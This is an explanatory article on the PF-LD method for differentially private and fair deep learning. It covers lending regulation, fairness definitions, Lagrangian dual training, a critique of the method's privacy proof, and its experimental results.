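# Ferdinando Fioretto's Lagrangian dual method for private and fair deep learning

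## Why fair training needs data that privacy rules withhold

Private and Fair Lagrangian Dual (PF-LD) is a method for training neural networks that is meant to make predictions treat demographic groups alike while revealing almost nothing about which group any person in the training data belongs to. Cuong Tran and Ferdinando Fioretto, then at Syracuse University, and Pascal Van Hentenryck, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, introduced it in *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (2020), and a version appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021. PF-LD turns a fairness rule into a penalty during training. The weight on that penalty, called a Lagrange multiplier, grows while the network keeps breaking the rule. PF-LD also adds random noise to every calculation that uses group membership.

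A lender might train a network on applicants' income, working hours, years in the current job and existing debts, but not their gender, to predict who will repay a loan. The network could still turn down far more women than men among the applicants who would have repaid, because working hours and job history correlate with gender. To find this gap, the lender has to count refusals separately for women and men. To shrink it by retraining, the lender has to repeat the count as the network changes. Both steps require a record of each applicant's gender, which in this example is the *sensitive attribute*, the demographic fact that defines the groups. A lender that is not allowed to collect this data, or to use it in building the model, cannot measure the gap or retrain the network to shrink it.

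### What the law allows

This conflict motivated the work of Tran and colleagues. They wrote in 2020 that US law "prevents using racial identifiers in the development of models" for consumer lending and credit scoring, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, can prevent the collection of racial attributes altogether.

The current rules are less absolute. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions (*§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). These include home loans, where lenders must ask for monitoring purposes, and voluntary self-tests, where they may ask in order to check their own compliance. Under the bureau's *Comment for 1002.6*, a lender judging creditworthiness may not consider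 answers that it is allowed to use only for a self-test. Lenders are also under less pressure to look for disparities, because a rule the bureau issued in April 2026, summarised in *12 CFR Part 1002*, removes liability for lending practices with unintended discriminatory effects. Two organisations are challenging the change in court, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

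The EU's AI Act already let providers of high-risk AI systems process "special categories" of personal data, such as racial or ethnic origin, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. Providers and deployers may use this data only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must apply state-of-the-art privacy-preserving measures, keep the data from other parties and delete it afterwards.

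PF-LD suits some of these regimes better than others. It protects a sensitive attribute only after someone has collected it, so it does not help a US car lender, which may not ask applicants their race in order to build a model. A mortgage lender already has race on file, which is closer to the situation PF-LD was designed for. Even then, training with a fairness penalty might count as using race in a credit decision, and adding noise does not settle that legal question. PF-LD fits Article 4a better, because the article permits using the attribute to correct bias but requires technical protection, and one risk is that outsiders could learn the attribute by querying the trained network.

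### Three definitions of fairness

Tran and colleagues use definitions of *group fairness*, which compare averages across groups and don't guarantee fairness to any individual. *Demographic parity* holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. *Equalized odds* holds when those rates are equal among people with the same true label. *Accuracy parity* holds when the model's error rate is the same for every group. For each definition, the *fairness violation* is the largest gap between any two groups, and a violation of zero means perfect fairness under that definition.

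The three can give conflicting results for the same model. In the invented counts below, a positive prediction means the lender approves the loan, and the true label is whether the applicant would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 20 |
| Would repay, and approved | 54 | 18 |
| Would default | 40 | 80 |
| Would default, but approved | 12 | 24 |
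| All approvals | 66 | 42 |
| Wrong decisions | 18 | 26 |

Equalized odds holds exactly. In each group, the lender approves 90% of the applicants who would repay (54 of 60 in group A and 18 of 20 in group B) and 30% of those who would default (12 of 40 and 24 of 80). Demographic parity fails, because the lender approves 66% of group A and 42% of group B, a violation of 24 percentage points. Accuracy parity also fails, because the error rate is 18% in group A (6 applicants refused who would repay and 12 approved who would default) and 26% in group B (2 and 24).

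The disagreement arises because the groups differ in p, the share of members who would repay. A model that approves 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group approves 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) of the group, or 0.3 + 0.6p. If p is 0.6 in one group and 0.2 in the other, the model approves 66% of the first group and 42% of the second. These rates could match only if the model approved repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which would make it useless to a lender.

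Suppose the lender retrains for demographic parity, and the new network approves 66 people in group B, the same number as in group A: all 20 who would repay and 46 of the 80 who would default. Decisions for group A don't change. Demographic parity now holds, but equalized odds fails, because the network approves 90% of repayers in group A and 100% in group B, and 30% of defaulters in group A and 57.5% in group B. Accuracy parity is further off than before, because the error rate in group B rises to 46%, against 18% in group A. PF-LD can work towards any of the three definitions, but someone has to choose which one, and that choice determines who gets loans.

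Formally, the authors compare each group with the whole population. In the first version of the example the lender approves 54% of all applicants, so group A sits 12 points above the population and group B 12 points below. Each definition becomes a set of equations of the form

population average − group average = 0.

When the permitted difference is zero, requiring each group's average to match the population's is the same as requiring all the groups' averages to match each other. Comparing groups with the population isolates the private information, because anyone with the features and labels can compute the population average, and only the group averages require the sensitive attribute.

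The paper's treatment of accuracy parity is a little loose. It defines parity both as equal error rates across groups and as equal average *loss* (the score that training tries to minimise), and it treats the two definitions as equivalent. They are equivalent if the loss simply counts mistakes. But the paper also assumes a differentiable loss, which gradient-based training requires, and such a loss usually depends on the network's confidence as well as on whether it was right. A group with a few confident mistakes can then have the same average loss as a group with many narrow ones, even though their error rates differ.

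### What the privacy guarantee covers

Exact group averages can expose a person. In the first version of the table, moving one approved applicant from group B to group A changes group B's approval rate from 42 out of 100 to 41 out of 99, or about 41.4%, and group A's from 66% to about 66.3%. An observer who knows all the decisions and every applicant's group but one can work out the missing group from the exact rates. A network trained on such averages carries some trace of them in its parameters.

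*Differential privacy* is the standard defence. It is a guarantee that changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output of a computation, which is possible only if the computation involves some randomness. Let M be the computation, here the whole training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible outputs,

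Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ.

The two numbers ε and δ make up the *privacy budget*, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. When δ is zero, changing one person's data can make any outcome at most 1.11 times as likely if ε is 0.1, and at most 2.72 times as likely if ε is 1. Suppose an observer knows everything else in the data and thinks an applicant is equally likely to belong to group A or group B. After studying the output, the observer can be at most about 52% confident of the applicant's group when ε is 0.1, and at most 73% confident when ε is 1. When ε is 5, the limit is above 99%, so the guarantee gives little practical protection against such an observer.

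Fioretto and his coauthors describe δ as the probability that the guarantee with ε alone fails. It has to be very small. For example, a procedure that published each person's group with probability 0.01, and otherwise released nothing about that person, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. With 10,000 applicants, it would expose the groups of about 100.

Ordinary differential privacy protects everything about a person, including whether they are in the data. Tran and colleagues use a narrower version, *attribute-level privacy*, which protects only the sensitive attribute. They split the dataset into a public part, with everyone's features and labels, and a sensitive part, with everyone's group. D and D′ then contain the same people with the same features and labels, and differ only in one person's group. The main part of training, where the network learns to predict repayment,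 needs no noise because it uses only the public part. The fairness terms are the only place where PF-LD has to limit each person's influence (by clipping) and add noise in proportion to the influence that remains (the sensitivity).

The drawback of PF-LD is that it doesn't protect features or labels. In the lending example, these are a person's income, debts and repayment record, which many applicants would mind having exposed more than their gender. If the network memorises some of this data and an outsider extracts it, PF-LD's privacy guarantee has not been violated. The guarantee also doesn't hide who was in the training data.

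Attribute-level privacy also does not stop anyone from guessing a person's group from the features. Suppose that 90% of the applicants with a certain combination of job, hours and work history are women. An observer who knows these facts about an applicant is 90% sure of her gender before the lender trains a model. Attribute-level privacy limits how much her own entry in the gender column can add to that confidence. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, it can rise to about 96% at most, but the guarantee cannot lower the initial 90%. Such guesses are routine in lending. Under the CFPB's rules, a lender that runs a self-test may infer an applicant's group by sight or surname when the applicant declines to answer. PF-LD's guarantee is therefore most useful when the features reveal little about the group, because otherwise an observer can already guess much of what it protects.

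### The setting

The method addresses classification with two outcomes. Each person has a set of features, a label of 0 or 1, such as defaulted or repaid, and a sensitive attribute that divides people into a finite number of groups, which can be more than two.

Once trained, the network takes only the features as input. Tran and colleagues call this assumption crucial because, in their intended applications, people cannot disclose the attribute when the model is used to assess them. The assumption also limits fair training. The lender in the example cannot set a lower threshold for group B, because the network is not given applicants' groups when it makes a decision. The network can only give more weight to features that are more common in group B, which also benefits applicants from group A who share them.

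During training, a data curator, perhaps the lender itself, must hold the true attributes. The curator computes the group averages from real records and then adds the noise. The privacy guarantee limits what outsiders can learn from the finished network, but it doesn't protect against the curator's own staff or a thief who copies the database. Randomized response replaces each person's attribute with a random substitute at a known rate before any analysis. If people make the replacement themselves, they don't have to trust a curator with their true attributes.

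An extension of PF-LD handles data in which only some people have reported their sensitive attribute, for cases where the curator lets them choose. In the US, Regulation B requires a lender that asks for this information for a self-test to tell applicants that they do not have to answer.

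## How the method enforces fairness and privacy, and what its proofs establish

### Penalties that grow during training

PF-LD builds on a method for training neural networks whose outputs must obey rules. Fioretto, Mak and colleagues developed it in *A Lagrangian Dual Framework for Deep Neural Networks with Constraints* (2020), mainly for energy systems, whose operators repeatedly solve optimisation problems that are slow to solve exactly. A network can learn to imitate the solver, but it may predict power flows that violate the laws of physics. The framework adds a penalty to the training loss for each broken rule and repeats three steps: train the network with the current penalty weights, measure how badly its predictions break each rule, and raise that rule's weight in proportion.

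These weights are Lagrange multipliers. Suppose the aim is to minimise f(y) subject to g(y) ≤ 0. The method minimises f(y) + λ · max(0, g(y)), where λ sets how heavily violations of the constraint are penalised. For any λ ≥ 0, the minimum of this penalised problem is no higher than the best value of f under the constraint, because the constrained solution is still allowed and its penalty is zero. The *Lagrangian dual* problem is to find the λ that makes this lower bound as high as possible. The argument assumes an exact minimum, which gradient descent on a neural network doesn't guarantee, so the theory motivates the training procedure but doesn't prove that it converges.

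*Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2020), a later version, compared adjustable multipliers with multipliers fixed at 1. On a bank-marketing dataset with two age groups, an ordinary network's rates of positive predictions differed by 0.45 between the groups. The fixed multiplier left the gap at 0.45 and cut accuracy from 82.6% to 77.4%, while the adjustable one reduced the gap to 0.12 with an accuracy of 81.4%. The choice mattered much less on census income data, where the gap fell from 0.185 to 0.063 with fixed multipliers and to 0.055 with adjustable ones. Adjusting the multipliers is therefore most useful when nobody knows a good value in advance.

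### Fair training without privacy

Fioretto and his coauthors trained a separate network for each group alongside the main one. F-LD, the non-private method inside PF-LD, needs only one network. It starts from the equations in the previous section, population average − group average = 0. Tran and colleagues write h(z) for the quantity being averaged, which is the network's output for demographic parity and equalized odds, and the loss for accuracy parity. They collect the population averages in a vector μ(D_P) and the group averages in a vector μ(D_G), and minimise

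J + λᵀ|μ(D_P) − μ(D_G)|.

J is the ordinary average loss. The second term is the sum of the sizes of the gaps, each weighted by its own multiplier. With two groups, demographic parity has two gaps and equalized odds has four, one for each combination of group and true label. In practice h has to be a score, such as a predicted probability, because a small change in the network's weights usually leaves a yes-or-no decision unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero and gradient descent can't use it.

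F-LD then works as follows:

1. Set every multiplier to zero.
2. Split the training data into small batches. For each batch, compute the gradient of the penalised loss (how much it changes with each of the network's weights) and move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.
3. After each full pass through the data, called an *epoch*, measure every gap over the whole dataset. Multiply each gap by a step size and add the result to its multiplier.
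4. Reduce any multiplier above a preset limit, λmax, to that limit, and begin the next epoch.

In the lending example, the multipliers start at zero, so the first epoch trains for accuracy alone. Suppose it ends with group A's approval rate 0.12 above the population's and group B's 0.12 below, and that the step size is 5. Both multipliers rise to 0.6, and the penalty becomes 0.6 × (0.12 + 0.12), or about 0.14. If the second epoch cuts both gaps to 0.05, the multipliers rise again, to 0.85. They never fall, because the size of a gap is never negative. Even a small gap will push its multiplier to λmax if it persists long enough. The choice of λmax matters because it limits how much accuracy the network can lose in exchange for fairness.

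### Where PF-LD clips and adds noise

F-LD uses group membership in two places: the batch gaps in step 2 and the dataset gaps in step 3. PF-LD changes both calculations.

The change to step 2 comes from DP-SGD, the standard method of private training. DP-SGD clips each person's gradient to limit that person's influence, then adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, as described in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025). With a clipping limit of 10, a gradient of length 25 shrinks to length 10 and keeps its direction, while a gradient of length 4 is unchanged. PF-LD clips only the gradients that make up the group averages, at a limit called C_p. It then adds noise with standard deviation σ_p · Δ_p to every coordinate, where Δ_p is the sensitivity and the trainer chooses σ_p.

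PF-LD doesn't clip the gradient of the ordinary loss or calibrate noise to it, but accuracy can still suffer because the noise for the fairness term affects the same weights that the network uses to predict repayment.

In step 3, PF-LD caps each person's h at C_d when it computes the group averages, and adds noise with standard deviation σ_d · Δ_d to each gap. A predicted probability never exceeds 1, so for demographic parity and equalized odds a C_d above 1 clips nothing and only increases the noise. Tran and colleagues set C_d to 5 in their experiments, so if their h was a probability, they added five times as much noise to the multipliers as they needed to.

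The noise also allows multipliers to fall. The printed algorithm caps them at λmax but sets no lower bound, so an unlucky noise draw in an early epoch could make a multiplier negative, and training would then reward unfairness. Resetting negative multipliers to zero would prevent this without weakening the privacy guarantee, because differential privacy allows any further processing of a result that is already private.

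### The proofs

When one person moves from one group to another, the population average stays the same and two group averages change. Tran and colleagues derive a limit on the effect for each step:

Δ_p ≤ 2 · C_p · λmax / (min|B_G| − 1) for a gradient step, and

Δ_d ≤ √2 · C_d / (min|D_G| − 1) for a multiplier update.

Here min|B_G| and min|D_G| are the sizes of the smallest group in the batch and in the dataset, respectively. With C_p = 10, λmax = 1 and ten people in the smallest group of a batch, the gradient bound is 2.2. With C_d = 5 and 900 people in the smallest group of the dataset, the multiplier bound is 0.008. Most of the harmful noise therefore enters through the gradient steps. PF-LD scales the gradient noise to λmax even in the first epoch, when the multipliers are zero and the fairness term has no effect. The multipliers are already private, so a trainer could avoid some of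 this noise by scaling it to the largest current multiplier instead.

Each noisy step uses up some of the privacy budget. Tran and colleagues keep count with *Rényi differential privacy*, a variant that measures how far one person's data can shift the distribution of outputs. The measure depends on a parameter α, and for a fixed α the losses from successive steps simply add up. If a gradient step costs ε_p and a multiplier update costs ε_d, then T epochs on n people cost

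T · n · ε_p / |B| + T · ε_d,

because each epoch has n/|B| batches and one multiplier update. To convert this total to an ordinary ε, the authors add ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). With 10,000 people, batches of 100 and 50 epochs, the total covers 5,000 gradient steps and 50 multiplier updates. If δ is 0.00001 and α is 20, the conversion alone adds 0.61. An overall ε of 1 then leaves 0.39 for all the steps together, or less than 0.0001 for each gradient step. Such small costs are possible partly because a given person appears in only 1% of the batches. Multiplier updates use everyone's data and get no such discount.

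Another theorem concerns the choice of C_p. It bounds the expected distance between the true fairness gradient and the private one by the sum of two terms:

2 · √S · σ_p · λmax · C_p / (min|B_G| − 1) + Σ λᵢ · (average excess of gradient length over C_p in group i).

S is the number of weights in the network. The first term is the error from noise, which grows with C_p. The second is the error from clipping, which shrinks as C_p grows because fewer gradients exceed the limit. The theorem therefore suggests using an intermediate C_p, and the experiments support this. A trainer can't calculate the best value directly, because the share of each group's gradients that exceeds the limit is private information. Tran and colleagues leave a private way of choosing C_p to later work.

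For larger networks, the formula doesn't give a useful value of C_p, because the theorem covers only one step at a time. With two groups, σ_p = 1 and 21 people in the smallest group of the batch, the noise term grows faster with C_p than the clipping term can shrink once the network has more than 400 weights. The bound is then lowest at C_p = 0, which removes the groups' gradients. Over thousands of steps, however, random noise partly cancels out, while the error from clipping can keep pointing in the same direction. A larger C_p can therefore work better in practice than the bound suggests.

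### Problems with the gradient bound

The printed proof of the gradient bound has three problems. The objections below come from working through the proof, not from a published critique. The AAAI page for the paper by Tran and colleagues showed no correction in May 2026.

The constant in the stated bound on the gradient's change is too small. Suppose a batch has two groups of ten, and every clipped gradient is either +C_p or −C_p along a single direction. Group 1 has nine of +C_p and one of −C_p, so its average is 0.8 C_p. Group 2 has ten of +C_p, so its average is C_p. If the −C_p member moves to group 2, group 1's average rises by 0.20 C_p, to C_p, and group 2's falls by 0.18 C_p, to 9/11 of C_p. With two groups, one is above the population average and the other below, so the two changes add together in the gradient of the penalty. If both multipliers are at λmax and the same group stays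 ahead, the gradient changes by 0.38 · C_p · λmax. The stated bound is 2/9 · C_p · λmax, or about 0.22 · C_p · λmax. Even if the bound used group 1's size after the move, it would only be 0.25 · C_p · λmax.

The proof assumes that removing one person shifts a group's average by at most C_p/(n − 1), where n is the size of the group. The shift can be larger, because the person's gradient and the group's average can lie on opposite sides of zero, up to 2 · C_p apart. Replacing the 2 in the bound with a 4 covers this case, but the trainer then has to double the noise to keep the same ε.

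**One person can reverse the direction of the penalty.** The gradient of |x| is the gradient of x when x is positive, and minus that gradient when x is negative. If a group's average is almost equal to the population's, moving one person can change which is larger, which reverses that group's contribution to the gradient. If the population and group gradients differ by C_p, the reversal changes the result by 2 · C_p · λmax, however large the group is. With 1,000 people in the smallest group, the stated bound is only 0.002 · C_p · λmax. The proof omits this case, which becomes more likely as training closes the gaps.

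The update formula that Tran and colleagues print lacks this jump, but it wrongly takes the absolute value of the difference between the gradients instead of the gradient of the absolute difference. Suppose group B's approval rate is below the population's, and raising one weight by a unit would raise the population's rate by 1 point and group B's by 3. The true gradient is −2, so gradient descent raises the weight and the gap narrows. The printed formula gives +2, which lowers the weight and widens the gap. Tran and colleagues measured reductions in unfairness, so their code probably used the true gradient, which has the jump.

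The value of the printed formula can also change by more than the bound. If group 1 has five gradients of +C_p and five of −C_p, and group 2 again has ten of +C_p, moving one −C_p member to group 2 changes the sum of the absolute differences from 1.00 C_p to 0.71 C_p. This change of 0.29 C_p exceeds the stated bound of 0.22 C_p.

**The amount of noise depends on private data.** The gradient bound uses the size of the smallest group in the batch, which is calculated from the attribute that PF-LD is meant to hide. If one person's move reduces that group from ten to nine, the divisor falls from 9 to 8 and the standard deviation of the noise rises by 12.5%. Because PF-LD adds separate noise to every weight, an observer who saw an update with 1,000 weights and knew everything except that person's group could estimate the standard deviation to within about 2%, and so could probably identify the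 group. The usual privacy proof for Gaussian noise rules this out by using the same amount of noise for both versions of the dataset.

Small batches cause a more basic failure. The sensitivity formula divides by zero when a batch contains only one person from a group. When it contains nobody from the group, the formula gives a negative sensitivity and there is no group average to compute. In one version of the authors' bank-marketing data, the smaller age group is 8% of the people, and their runtime tests on bank data use batches of 16, 64 and 256. About 26% of random batches of 16 would contain nobody from the smaller group and another 37% would contain one person, so the bound would be undefined or meaningless for about 63% of them. For batches of 64, the figure is about 3%. Equalized odds makes the problem worse because it divides each group by true label. If half the smaller group had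 each label, about 47% of batches of 64 would have at most one person in at least one half.

The multiplier bound is sounder. For all three definitions of fairness, h is a probability or a loss, so it is never negative. A person's value and the group's average therefore differ by at most C_d, and the stated constant holds. The absolute value also causes no jump, because the update uses the size of the gap rather than its gradient. The noise still depends on a private count, but in a group of 900, one person changes it by only about 0.1%.

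### What follows, and possible repairs

As printed, the proof doesn't establish the ε that Tran and colleagues state for PF-LD. That gap doesn't show that their trained networks leak anyone's group, which would take a successful attack on a trained model. The counterexamples use extreme gradients and assume an observer who can see individual updates, whereas an outsider normally sees only the finished network.

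The simplest way to fix the problem with group counts is to divide each group's total gradient by a fixed public number, such as a rough estimate of how many members of the smaller group a batch will contain. Moving one person between groups then changes each of the two totals by at most C_p. The sensitivity is 2 · C_p · λmax divided by the public number, so the original constant is correct. An empty group contributes zero. But the averages are wrong whenever a batch's real count differs from the public number. A trainer who wants true averages for most batches can set a public minimum group size m, divide by m only when a group has fewer than m members, and use 4 · C_p · λmax / m as the sensitivity.

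The trainer can remove the jump by using a noisy estimate of each gap to decide which way to push. PF-LD already computes noisy gaps once per epoch, but it takes the absolute value before adding the noise. If it added the noise first, the sign of the result could set the direction for the next epoch and its size could update the multiplier, without further privacy loss. The sign would sometimes be wrong, mostly when the gap was small and an error did little harm. Multipliers could no longer become negative, because the amounts added to them would never be negative.

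Yaghini and colleagues' later method, RaCO-DP, uses related solutions. For each batch, it builds a noisy table of predictions by group and predicted class, then uses the table to estimate group sizes and the gaps. It replaces the absolute value with inequalities that limit how far each group's rate may exceed everyone else's. RaCO-DP selects each person for a batch independently at random, an assumption behind the usual reduction in privacy loss for small batches. Tran and colleagues' privacy accounting relies on the same kind of sampling, so a version of PF-LD that shuffled the data and split it into batches would need a different calculation.

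## What the authors' experiments found

### Datasets and comparison methods

Tran and colleagues tested PF-LD on three public datasets. Bank covers 11,162 people whom a Portuguese bank phoned to sell term deposits, and the task is to predict who signed up. The main version in the public UCI Machine Learning Repository has 45,211 records. The sensitive attribute is age, which the authors split into two groups, and into three and five in further versions of the data. Income holds 45,222 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Compas covers 6,150 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who reoffended.

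The extra versions of Bank bring the number of datasets to five. The authors trained each method on every dataset under each of the three fairness definitions and recorded accuracy and fairness violation, which gives 30 results per method. The networks had two hidden layers, and the privacy budget was ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The results table in the arXiv version reports averages from five-fold cross-validation, in which the authors split the data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

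They compared PF-LD with four other methods. One was a plain network trained only for accuracy. Two were fair but not private, one by Zafar and colleagues (2017) and one by Agarwal and colleagues (2018). Agarwal's method trains a series of classifiers and puts more weight on whichever fairness rule the last one broke. The fourth, from Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro's *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020), was the only one of the four that was private.

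### How the private rival works

Mozannar and colleagues protect the sensitive attribute with randomized response. With k groups, the probability that a person keeps their true group, instead of getting one of the others at random, is

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1).

At ε = 1, a scrambled record keeps its true group label with probability 0.73 when there are two groups, 0.58 when there are three and 0.40 when there are five. Because the scrambled records are already private, a trainer can run any fair training method on them, as often as needed, without any further loss of privacy.

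However, scrambling hides unfairness. Suppose 80 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and a lender approves 30% of the minority and 60% of everyone else. After randomized response at ε = 1, about 306 people are labeled as minority, but only 58 of them belong to it. The approval rate is about 54% among the 306 and 59% among the rest. The true gap of 30 points now looks like a gap of about 5, so a training method that tolerates 5 points would not correct it.

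Mozannar and colleagues proved that a model that ignores the scrambled attribute when it makes predictions is perfectly fair to the true groups exactly when it is perfectly fair to the scrambled ones. But real training only gets close to perfect fairness, and in that case the scrambled gap understates the true one. Their method therefore adds a second step, which uses the known frequency of label swaps to work back to the true rates, then adjusts the model's decisions to even them out. On the census income data, this step lowered the violation at every privacy level they tried, but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

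Tran and colleagues describe their version of the rival method as Agarwal's fair training applied to scrambled data, which is only the method's first step. They had a reason to leave out the correction that follows, since it uses each person's scrambled attribute when making each decision, and PF-LD is meant for settings where the model gets no attribute at all. But this means they compared PF-LD with the less fair half of the method. The rival was also a logistic regression, a simpler model than PF-LD's network, so some of the difference in accuracy may have nothing to do with privacy or fairness.

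### How much fairness improved, and at what cost

The table gives six of the fifteen fairness violations for PF-LD, chosen to include its largest successes and its failures.

| Dataset and fairness definition | Violation, plain network | Violation, PF-LD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, demographic parity | 0.181 | 0.019 | −90% |
| Income, accuracy parity | 0.114 | 0.061 | −46% |
| Bank (two groups), demographic parity | 0.299 | 0.126 | −58% |
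| Bank (three groups), equalized odds | 0.244 | 0.279 | +14% |
| Bank (five groups), equalized odds | 0.271 | 0.297 | +10% |
| Compas, accuracy parity | 0.024 | 0.031 | +29% |

The best result is for demographic parity on Income, where PF-LD removed nine-tenths of the gap while accuracy fell from 0.848 to 0.799. According to UCI's codebook, 75.2% of the complete records are for people who earned $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts "no" for everyone is right 75.2% of the time. It also satisfies demographic parity perfectly because it gives nobody a positive prediction. The plain network beats this baseline by 9.6 points and PF-LD beats it by 4.7, so adding fairness and privacy removed about half of the network's advantage over the baseline.

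The tradeoff was worse for accuracy parity on the Income dataset. Accuracy fell to 0.782, only 3 percentage points better than always answering "no", and more than half of the accuracy gap between groups remained.

On Bank, PF-LD cut the demographic parity gap from 0.299 to 0.126, while the non-private methods reached 0.030. In the AAAI version, which discusses only the Bank results, Tran and colleagues call PF-LD's violations "competitive" with those of the non-private methods. That description is hard to justify because PF-LD's gap was about four times as large, though it was still much smaller than the plain network's.

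Tran and colleagues also claim that PF-LD consistently reduces violations, but the last three rows of the table contradict this. The Compas result probably means little, because the plain network had almost no unfairness to remove. Each test fold has about 1,230 people, so if the groups are of similar size and the model is wrong about a third of the time, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.02 between two groups that the model treats identically.

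The two Bank failures are more informative, because there was plenty of unfairness to remove. Equalized odds with five groups divides people by age group and true label, which makes ten cells. Even if the cells were equal in size, a batch of 256 would have only about 26 people in each, and PF-LD scales its noise to the smallest cell. The noise probably drowned out the fairness signal. The increases are small, so it is safer to conclude that PF-LD did not help in these two settings than that it did harm.

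### The comparison with the private rival

PF-LD did better than the rival in 27 of the 30 results. The exceptions were accuracy on Income under accuracy parity, and the violations on Compas under accuracy parity and demographic parity. The authors' full table therefore contradicts the AAAI version's statement that PF-LD has lower violations than the rival across all fairness definitions and benchmarks.

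A count of wins also gives a difference of 0.001 the same weight as a difference of 0.1, and some of the 27 wins were within one standard deviation. Others came where the rival method did very poorly. PF-LD had the lower violation on equalized odds with three and five groups, but both methods were less fair there than the plain network. A lender in that position would have done better to train the plain network, which uses no sensitive data and so has none to protect.

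The AAAI version adds a stronger test on Bank. Tran and colleagues ran both methods 100 times at several values of ε between 0.4 and 1, and a paired t-test gave p < 0.001 in every setting. The differences are very unlikely to come from the randomness of training. They could still be small, because with 100 pairs of runs an average difference of about a third of a standard deviation is enough to reach that threshold. They also don't all favour PF-LD, which the authors describe as more accurate and fairer "in most cases". PF-LD's results varied less from run to run, which matters to someone who will train a model only once.

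PF-LD requires people to trust a data holder with their true group and randomized response does not, so even a clear win would not settle which method to use. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, call these the central and local models of differential privacy. Local privacy normally needs much more noise, so a central method should do better at the same ε. Randomized response is also no longer the best local method, since Ghoukasian and Asoodeh designed ways of scrambling the attribute that reduced unfairness in the training data more than existing local mechanisms did.

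The privacy budgets may not be equal either. Randomized response meets ε = 1 exactly, with δ = 0, but PF-LD's stated ε depends on the proof with the gaps described above. If PF-LD needs more noise than the experiments used, its true results at ε = 1 would be worse than the published ones.

A 2019 method by Jagielski and colleagues would have been a closer match for PF-LD, since it also protects only the sensitive attribute and assumes a trusted data holder. Tran and colleagues left it out partly because Mozannar's method has better theoretical limits on its error. When Mozannar and colleagues compared the two methods, they noted that the limit on the error of their own first step does not get worse as privacy gets stronger, but they added that discrimination under local privacy is "significantly more impacted by the privacy level". Tran and colleagues therefore compared PF-LD with the method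 whose fairness is more affected by privacy.

### Why accuracy falls as privacy weakens

In the AAAI experiments, PF-LD's accuracy fell slightly and its fairness improved as ε rose. A higher ε means weaker privacy and less noise, which would normally make a model more accurate.

When ε is small, PF-LD's fairness penalty is so noisy that it barely affects training, and the network stays about as accurate and unfair as the plain one. A larger ε allows less noise per step, or more steps with the same noise, so training gets a clearer signal about the gaps and reduces them at some loss of accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues saw the same pattern in the first step of their own method, where error began to rise only once privacy was weak enough for the fairness constraint to have any effect.

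High accuracy at a small ε can therefore mean that the fairness part of the training has stopped working, so it doesn't show that privacy did little harm. Only the fairness violation shows whether this has happened.

### Choosing the clipping limit

The authors tried clipping the fairness gradients on Bank at limits (C_p) of 1, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000, with ε between 0.5 and 2. Limits of 10 to 20 gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness.

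They also counted how often gradients exceeded the limit. At C_p = 1, a very large share did, so clipping removed much of the information about the gaps, and violations fell only slowly as ε rose. At C_p = 100, most gradients in both groups were below the limit, so clipping left them unchanged, but the noise was ten times what it was at C_p = 10. Very high limits reduced both accuracy and fairness.

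The range of 10 to 20 is specific to these networks and these data, since the length of a gradient depends on both. Someone with a new dataset would have to search again, and the search would cause further privacy loss. The privacy budget that Tran and colleagues calculate covers a single training run. A lender who trains with six different limits, compares the violations and keeps the best network has used the sensitive attribute in all six runs and again in the comparison.

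### When some people withhold the attribute

The arXiv version extends the method to data with missing group attributes. People who withhold their group still contribute to the ordinary loss and the population averages, and only the group averages have to be computed from people who disclosed their group.

Tran and colleagues write that missing values allow PF-LD to add less noise, but their formula implies the opposite. It divides the sensitivity by r, the share of people whose attribute is known. If r is 0.5, the sensitivity doubles, because an average over fewer people depends more on each of them.

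The experimental results match the formula better than they match the text. Violations were smaller when fewer values were missing, as expected if missing data mean fewer people to learn from and more noise.

People who choose to disclose their group may also differ from those who don't, and reducing the noise would not correct for that. Mozannar and colleagues showed that, for a model that uses only the features, the gap in equalized odds among those who disclosed approaches the true gap as the data grow, provided that the decision to disclose depends only on a person's group and true label. If high earners in group B were instead more willing to disclose than low earners, the lender would see mostly the applicants in group B whom the network treats well, and would underestimate the gap however many people answered. Demographic parity requires a stricter condition, because disclosure that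 depends on the true label can also distort the result. If those who would repay are more willing to disclose, the approval rate among the people who answered will be too high.

### Training time

Tran and colleagues timed one pass through the Bank data on a 2013 laptop. The figures below are seconds per epoch for networks with two hidden layers.

| Batch size | Plain | Fair only (F-LD) | Private only | Private and fair (PF-LD) |
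|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 256 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

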